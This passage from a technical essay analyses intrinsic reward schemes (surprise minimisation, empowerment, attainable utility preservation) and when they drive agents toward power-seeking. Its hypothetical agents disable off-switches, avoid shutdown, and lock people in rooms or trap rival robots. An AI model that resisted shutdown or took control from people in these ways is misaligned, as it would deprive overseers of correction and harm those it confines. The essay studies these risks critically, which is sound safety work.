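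The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could hide without penalty, since hiding would preserve its ability to pursue the test goals. Turner and colleagues also mention an earlier proposal to limit side effects by minimising empowerment, on the grounds that agents with more control tend to cause larger side effects. They object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

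An agent that compared the present with its starting state would incur a penalty for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. SMiRL has a similar problem because it compares each state with the past. Attainable utility preservation compares acting with doing nothing at the same moment, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

| Event | Surprise minimisation | Attainable utility preservation |
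|---|---|---|
| A new person walks in | Penalty if the view is unfamiliar | No penalty if the agent does nothing |
| The agent breaks a machine | Penalty if the result looks unfamiliar | Penalty if it changes what the agent could achieve |
| The agent breaks machines routinely | Penalty fades | Penalty for each change in what it could achieve |
| The agent disables its off-switch | Penalty if the result looks unfamiliar | Penalty, if the agent compares outcomes far enough ahead |

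Attainable utility preservation is therefore a better objective than SMiRL for limiting side effects. Surprise minimisation can even give an agent a reason to interfere with people or other machines to keep its surroundings still. But attainable utility preservation needs a safe way to do nothing and good estimates of what the agent could achieve.

The simplest version of the method failed a test in which the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. Suppose a test goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and later rewards count for slightly less, with a discount factor of 0.996. The agent can attain a total of 250 if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing for one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though being switched off would lose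 the agent about 250. Turner and colleagues propose comparing the two choices several steps later, when an agent that kept doing nothing would already be off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method also scales to complex environments.

### When normal conditions are bad

A surprise minimiser has a more basic problem if the conditions it learns from are harmful. Suppose the agent has taken 100 readings in the house at 12 degrees, with a spread of 1, and someone then repairs the heating. The temperature would be just as steady at 20 degrees, but the agent's first reading there would be, on average, 32 nats more surprising than another reading at 12. After 100 readings at 20, each new one would still be 1.4 nats more surprising than if the house had stayed at 12.

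Looking further ahead doesn't lead the agent to raise the temperature. In the weather example, entering the hut brought a penalty, but the hut made up for it by being steadier than the outside. Here both temperatures are equally steady, so staying at the new one never makes up for the penalty of the change, however long the episode lasts. The agent would raise the temperature only if a task reward outweighed that penalty.

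Berseth and colleagues did not test harmful starting conditions. The closest evidence is the Tetris agent that copied a picture placed in its record, whether or not this was a good way to play.

Designers can reduce the problem by filling the record with examples of good behaviour, as in *Walk*, or by clearing it when conditions change. Both require someone to judge which conditions are good, because this cannot be determined from the reward for predictability.

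### How the end of an episode is scored

An agent may also avoid unfamiliar states by ending the episode. Whether it gains by this depends on how the rewards it gives up compare with the score for ending, which is usually zero. SMiRL's reward in Tetris is never positive, but with a Gaussian model it can be positive or negative. For one reading, the average reward, again leaving out the constant, is

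average reward = −log σ − 0.5

The choice of units can determine whether an agent gains reward by ending an episode early. Suppose the height of a robot's head varies with a spread of 0.1 metres. The average reward is 1.8 nats per step, so the robot loses reward by ending early. If the designer records the same height in centimetres, the spread is 10, the average reward is −2.8 nats per step, and the robot gains by ending early.

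Berseth and colleagues used training measures that remove this effect, such as invulnerability in Doom and fixed-length episodes. If every episode has the same number of steps, changing the units adds the same amount to every policy's total reward.

Active inference has the same difficulty. In the grid with two food sources, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to choose a score for running out of energy, with lower scores being better. They tried three values:

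- At 0, death had no cost. Unless the agent kept strictly to its best-scoring action, it ranked being nearly dead above being well fed, which in effect rewarded it for starving.
- At 1,382, the agent was strongly averse to risk. When its energy was low, its behaviour became almost completely predictable.
- At 100, the value they used in the main experiments, the agent avoided death and still varied its behaviour.

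Of the three values, only 1,382 is consistent with the agent's stated preferences, which give death a probability of one in a million. Under those preferences, each step spent dead carries a penalty of 13.8 nats, which adds up to about 1,382 over endless steps with a discount factor of 0.99. A score of 100 corresponds to giving death a probability of 37%. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that the choice of value affects behaviour. However, the three values led to nearly the same behaviour when the agent always took its best-scoring action.

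A score of zero is the worst an occupancy agent can get, because it gains entropy from its actions while it lives. The same score is the best an active inference agent can get, because it accumulates risk and ambiguity, and neither can be negative.

Attainable utility preservation can deter an agent from completing its task. In Turner and colleagues' grids, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can no longer earn anything from the test goals. The penalty then equals the total attainable reward, and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. If λ is 1.2, this reward is −0.2, so the agent never finishes its task.

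## When does a reward for predictability or control lead to power-seeking?

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for gaining abilities. A reward for predictability has no such penalty, and a reward for empowerment encourages the agent to gain them. Either reward can set an agent against the people around it, because people make the world less predictable and limit what the agent can do. An agent rewarded for predictability may take power from others but gain only as much as it needs to keep its surroundings stable, while an agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to keep gaining more.

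### Other agents as sources of disorder

In their paper on information capture, Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with this kind of reward shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, since that would remove its uncertainty about them. They add that a robot deployed without safeguards among living things might trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would avoid more uncertainty.

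Suppose a robot shares a house with a person who is equally likely to be in any of four rooms each hour. Like the goat in the field, the person adds 2 bits to the entropy of the robot's pooled beliefs, and locking the person in one room would remove those 2 bits. Following a printed timetable would not protect the person from being locked in, because pooled entropy also counts movements the robot can predict.

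Cooperation can also benefit the robot in a different way. Suppose the house has four lamps that flicker at random unless the person keeps repairing them, and each flickering lamp adds 1 bit. The robot faces 2 bits from the person's movements if the person is free to keep the lamps steady, and 4 bits from the lamps if the person is locked up. It therefore does better to leave the door open, but only until it learns to repair the lamps itself, so the exception in the warning protects people only while they are useful to the robot.

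The warning is a prediction, since each of the team's experiments had a single learning agent, and the things it stopped were particles, a bouncing box and game monsters. The monsters are the closest of these to living things. The agent rewarded for niche creation usually shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned left and right to watch the area it had cleared. The IC2 agent sought out and shot monsters more often, so the niche-creation agent seems to have used only enough force to get a quiet view. But monsters in *DefendTheCenter* don't bargain, learn or repair anything, so we can't tell from the game whether a robot would spare someone who did.

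Whether several robots come into conflict also depends on what they are doing. If two robots both stand still, neither creates disorder for the other to remove. Conflict is more likely while each has to move around to find and stop other things. As with the flipping lamp, a robot that could get the same score by moving to an empty house would have no reason to trap anyone.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

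A robot that locks someone in a room takes away most of that person's power, but all it needs for itself is control of one door. To say whether it has sought power, one needs a measure of power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* refines average optimal value into this one:

power of a state = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average over goals of (best attainable reward from that state − reward for being there now)

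Each goal is a reward function, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent cannot change its current state. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so that power stays finite as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there. It will go to the state with the highest reward, so its power is the average of the highest of n random draws, which is n ÷ (n + 1). If the agent can tell the states apart, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of n.

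| States the agent can reach and stay in | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (switched off) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |

Here the two measures rank the positions the same way, but they grow differently as options are added. Power cannot exceed 1 in this example, so an agent with sixteen options can gain little more power, while its empowerment still rises by 1 bit each time the number of options doubles.

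The measures can also rank positions differently, because power depends on the chosen goals. The paper acknowledges that if every goal rewarded only being switched off, the off state would have the highest power. Empowerment needs no list of goals, but it values a choice of sixteen lamp colours more than the ability to open one door. The paper argues that its measure gives sensible results in cases where empowerment does not.

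### Most reward functions and one reward function

The paper's theorems show that, in many environments, seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good or go to any of three rooms and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. The off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on.

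The general result replaces the three rooms with sets of possible futures. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Being switched off usually leaves only one future, so most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents. It covers decision procedures that can be made to pursue different outcomes by changing their parameters, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. From this, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

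None of this shows whether a reward for predictability leads to power-seeking. The theorems could apply to SMiRL if the record of the episode counted as part of the state. But shuffling the rewards among all combinations of state and record would break the rule that familiar states earn more. Hardly any of the shuffled reward functions would still reward predictability, so a result that holds for most of them need not hold for those that do.

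It makes more sense to shuffle which state is familiar. If a designer picked one of the four states at random and filled the agent's record with copies of it, the agent would stay on in three cases out of four. In practice, though, the record comes from the agent's own experience.

A reward for minimising surprise can lead a robot to seek shutdown in a noisy house and avoid it in a quiet one. Suppose a robot has taken 100 readings in a house that spends equal time in four different states, so that each reading carries about 2 bits of surprise. Its model counts how often each reading occurs, starting every count at one. If the robot switches itself off, it gets the same new reading at every later step. The first carries 6.7 bits of surprise, but from the 35th onwards each carries less than 2. Switching off therefore gives the robot less total surprise if about 100 steps or more remain and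 the scoring continues while it is off. In a house where nothing ever changed, switching off would only add surprise. Early in their training on Doom, SMiRL agents learned to end the game as soon as possible.

A reward for empowerment favours staying on whenever that would leave the agent with some influence, because an agent that is off has none. This argument doesn't need a theorem about most reward functions.

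### How well the theorems predict real agents

The theorems have also met criticism as predictions about AI in general. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue it.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

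Each is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad finds money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank for it, because he has other values. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that this behaviour would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but does not show that agents would set out to disempower people. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also conjectures that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad objects that it offers no extended argument for this.

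In one of his objections, a designer replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger is therefore easy to remedy, or a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of available states was never a good guide to what it would do.

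The answer to this puzzle depends on which kind of intrinsic reward the agent has. A surprise minimiser gains nothing from the size of Dreamland and would go there only to avoid surprises. An empowerment maximiser that could reach any of 1,024 dream states in one step, and tell them apart, would have 10 bits of empowerment and might stay. But if it looked far enough ahead, it would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching Dreamland off.

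Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. The objection is especially relevant to agents with intrinsic rewards, because their designers write down a particular formula, but that formula may itself reward trapping people.

He also argues that capable systems learn enough about human values to avoid dramatic mistakes. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. One answer in a chat is weak evidence about what an agent would do. The argument also depends on training that covers human values. An agent trained from scratch to minimise surprise could score perfectly without learning anything about them.

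Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He describes a position by the set of lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival will usually meet at least the weaker condition, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying.

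Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict all of these choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets the agent give any one outcome a 50% probability, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should choose A, which guarantees a good outcome, while B gives only an 83% chance of one. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should choose B, which gives a 50% chance of that outcome instead of 33%.

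A reward for predictability does not by itself determine which kind of power an agent will value, because that also depends on the conditions the agent is used to. A surprise minimiser that is used to a wide range of conditions, with only one event unfamiliar, benefits most from being able to prevent that event. One that is used to a single condition benefits most from being able to bring that condition about.

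Tarsney thinks power is a better guide when agents have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility would find such power at least as good as any other position. But it may be indifferent to gaining that power. If its surroundings will stay perfectly still, for example, it gains nothing from more power.

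The agent stops being indifferent once something might disturb it later. If a visitor has a 1% chance of moving the furniture at each step, this adds only 0.08 bits of entropy per step, but 81 bits over 1,000 steps. An agent with a long horizon may therefore accept considerable surprise now to keep the visitor out permanently. This is probably the most direct route from a reward for predictability to power-seeking, and it does not require the agent to value power itself.

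### Would an optimal learner seek power out of curiosity?

A much stronger claim comes from Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They argue that an ideal learning agent seeks power because of curiosity, and not only because power helps it to earn reward. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The argument has five steps:

1. AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfect learner. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by how well it fits experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it.
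2. Self-AIXI is a version that learns. Instead of searching through all future plans, it predicts its own actions from a weighted mixture of policies.
3. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the distance between the optimal policy and this mixture.
4. They identify the same distance inside variational empowerment, the estimate of empowerment that relies on a decoder to work out actions from outcomes.
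5. As the agent learns, the distance shrinks to zero, so they conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

The central equation is, in words,

variational empowerment = empowerment − distance between the optimal policy and the agent's mixture

The last step doesn't establish that the agent gains any influence. Shrinking the distance brings the estimate up to the true value without changing the true value. A better decoder raised the estimate for the faulty switch from 0.20 to 0.53 bits, but it didn't make the switch work any better. As another example, suppose the agent earns reward for sitting in the unlit room, where nothing it does affects the lamp. It learns to sit there, its mixture matches the optimal policy, and both the distance and its empowerment are zero.

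The fourth step also has a problem, because Hayashi and Takahashi set the decoder's ideal output equal to the optimal policy. A policy gives an action a probability beforehand, while a decoder estimates that probability from the result. If an agent tosses a coin to set the faulty switch, its policy gives "on" a probability of 50%, but a good decoder gives it 90% when the lamp is lit. For a single action, the two are equal only if the result contains no information about the action, in which case the agent's actions have no influence.

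The new penalty is also hard to interpret. The abstract presents it as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the paper later explains that setting the penalty's weight to zero gives the original agent. With a positive weight, the rule as printed discourages actions that the optimal policy favours more than the mixture does, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. An appendix gives the weight as positive in one place and negative in another. The rule also refers to the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't yet know.

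Finally, the paper treats empowerment and curiosity as much the same drive. They differ in the flicker room, where an agent gains 1 bit of information at every tick but has no empowerment. A curious agent could watch the lamp there indefinitely without seeking power.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent that must choose between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both give the same short-term reward. An agent that considers only that reward may be indifferent, while one with a bonus for empowerment prefers the region with more actions. This is correct, and it means that an agent can seek power without needing it for any further goal. But the preference comes from the bonus, and the paper has not shown that an optimal learner has one.

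### Would a mortal agent learn to care?

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) agree that some agents need empowerment but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They consider agents that are part of the physical world, so that damage can affect their sensors, their limbs and even how they choose actions. Such agents are mortal in the sense that they can enter states from which they never recover, and they drift towards those states unless they act to prevent it. To stay alive, they need a homeostatic drive, which keeps their internal condition within safe limits.

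The paper argues that the best way to stay alive for a long time in an unpredictable world is to keep as much influence as possible over whatever affects survival. An agent that maximises empowerment over a long horizon would avoid dying or drifting into situations with few ways out.

Care for others is supposed to follow from the same drive. Other agents can expand or limit the futures an agent can reach, and agents that cooperate can often reach more futures than any could alone. An agent would therefore benefit from keeping reliable partners healthy and free to act. It may also come to treat a partner as an extension of itself if it can predict and coordinate with that partner. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that such an agent would be wary of drastic steps, because irreversible actions destroy options.

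This is a plausible account of why an agent would look after a useful partner. It has the same weakness as the exception in the IC2 warning, since the agent would look after the partner only as long as the partner adds more options than it takes away. Wariness of irreversible actions protects people better against being killed than against being imprisoned, because an agent that can still release its prisoner has lost no options.

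The paper has no experiments of its own, and the most relevant one it cites suggests that care for others has to be built in. In that study, two agents each had to maintain their internal condition to survive. Agents helped a partner only when the partner's need counted as part of their own drive, not when they could merely observe the partner's condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support for their idea that the self can expand to include others. But if the researchers had to add the partner's need to the agent's drive, then vulnerability and a shared world were not enough to make the agents help.

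They also cite an experiment with the maximum occupancy principle in which an agent controlled its own movements and affected those of a pet. When the score included the pet's states, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more, although nobody had written a reward for helping. But the score counts variety in the pet's movements regardless of what causes it, so an agent that chased a frightened pet around the room could also score well.

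Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off. Suppose an agent has 4 bits of empowerment, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before its actions have any effect. Its empowerment is then 3.6 bits. Disabling the switch would restore the other 0.4 bits, so the agent would leave the switch alone only if losing the owner's cooperation reduced its empowerment by more than that. They suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities. They give no evidence for either claim.

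### Whose influence, and at whose expense?

Experiments with more than one empowerment maximiser are a better test of whether these agents cooperate. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as noise. In the simplest case, with a single direction of influence,

empowerment = ½ log₂ (1 + own effect ÷ (sensor noise + effects of others))

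If an agent's effect has a strength of 3 and the sensor noise is 1, its empowerment is 1 bit. If a second agent adds effects with a strength of 2, the first agent's empowerment falls to half a bit. The first agent can recover the loss by moving to where the second cannot affect it, or by making the second less able to act.

The program searches for an equilibrium in which no agent could raise its empowerment by spreading its effort differently. Each agent then takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next step, assuming the others do nothing in the meantime.

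The first test linked two pendulums with a tendon, and each agent maximised its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when their strengths were comparable, but a dominance hierarchy formed when one was stronger. The objective was the same in both cases, so cooperation here depended on the balance of strength. This is a reason to doubt that a far more capable machine would cooperate with people just to keep its own options open. But the system is very simple, and a partner's actions enter the formula only as interference, so it leaves out any help a partner might deliberately give.

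The second test used a simulated flock of 125 agents. In the standard model, agents gradually adopt the same heading. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock instead split into two bands heading in opposite directions. No agent was in charge, so the result is more a change in how the group organises itself than a case of one agent gaining at another's expense. Earlier work on a similar objective, which rewards agents for keeping many different future views within reach, produced flocks that stayed together and aligned. The paper concludes that the choice of what agents sense about their futures matters.

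The paper also defines an altruistic agent, which chooses actions to maximise the empowerment of one other agent. This is different from influencing that agent. For example, a robot raises a person's empowerment by handing them the key to a room. If it keeps the key and can decide where the person goes, it has increased only its own empowerment.

Helping one person in this way can still harm another. Suppose Ana and Ben share a heater with sixteen settings. Every evening a coin toss decides who sets it, and both see the result. Each has 4 bits of influence over the temperature on half the evenings, or 2 bits on average. The table shows what happens if a robot changes the arrangement.

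| Who sets the heater | Ana | Ben | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben, by coin toss | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Ana only | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Robot only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

A robot that maximises its own empowerment takes the heater for itself. A robot that maximises Ana's empowerment gives the heater to her, and Ben loses all his influence. Maximising the total for Ana and Ben does not protect Ben either, because the total is 4 bits whether they share the heater or Ana controls it alone. A robot that maximised the smaller of their two scores would let them share.

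An objective based on human empowerment therefore has to specify whose influence counts and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. It also has the problem that Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig identified, since a robot could rewire the heater in the same way as the lift without reducing anyone's empowerment. Measuring human power by the goals people can attain would detect the rewiring.

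Goals also affect whether one person's power comes at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would give way if another suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to come at least partly at others' expense when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

Suppose Ana controls the heater and both she and Ben want 20 degrees. Ben gets the temperature he wants despite having no influence over it, so a robot that considered only his present goal would detect no harm. But if he wanted 17 degrees tomorrow, he would depend on Ana's goodwill. This dependence counts as a loss of power today under a measure that averages over many goals he might have, though someone still has to choose which goals to include.
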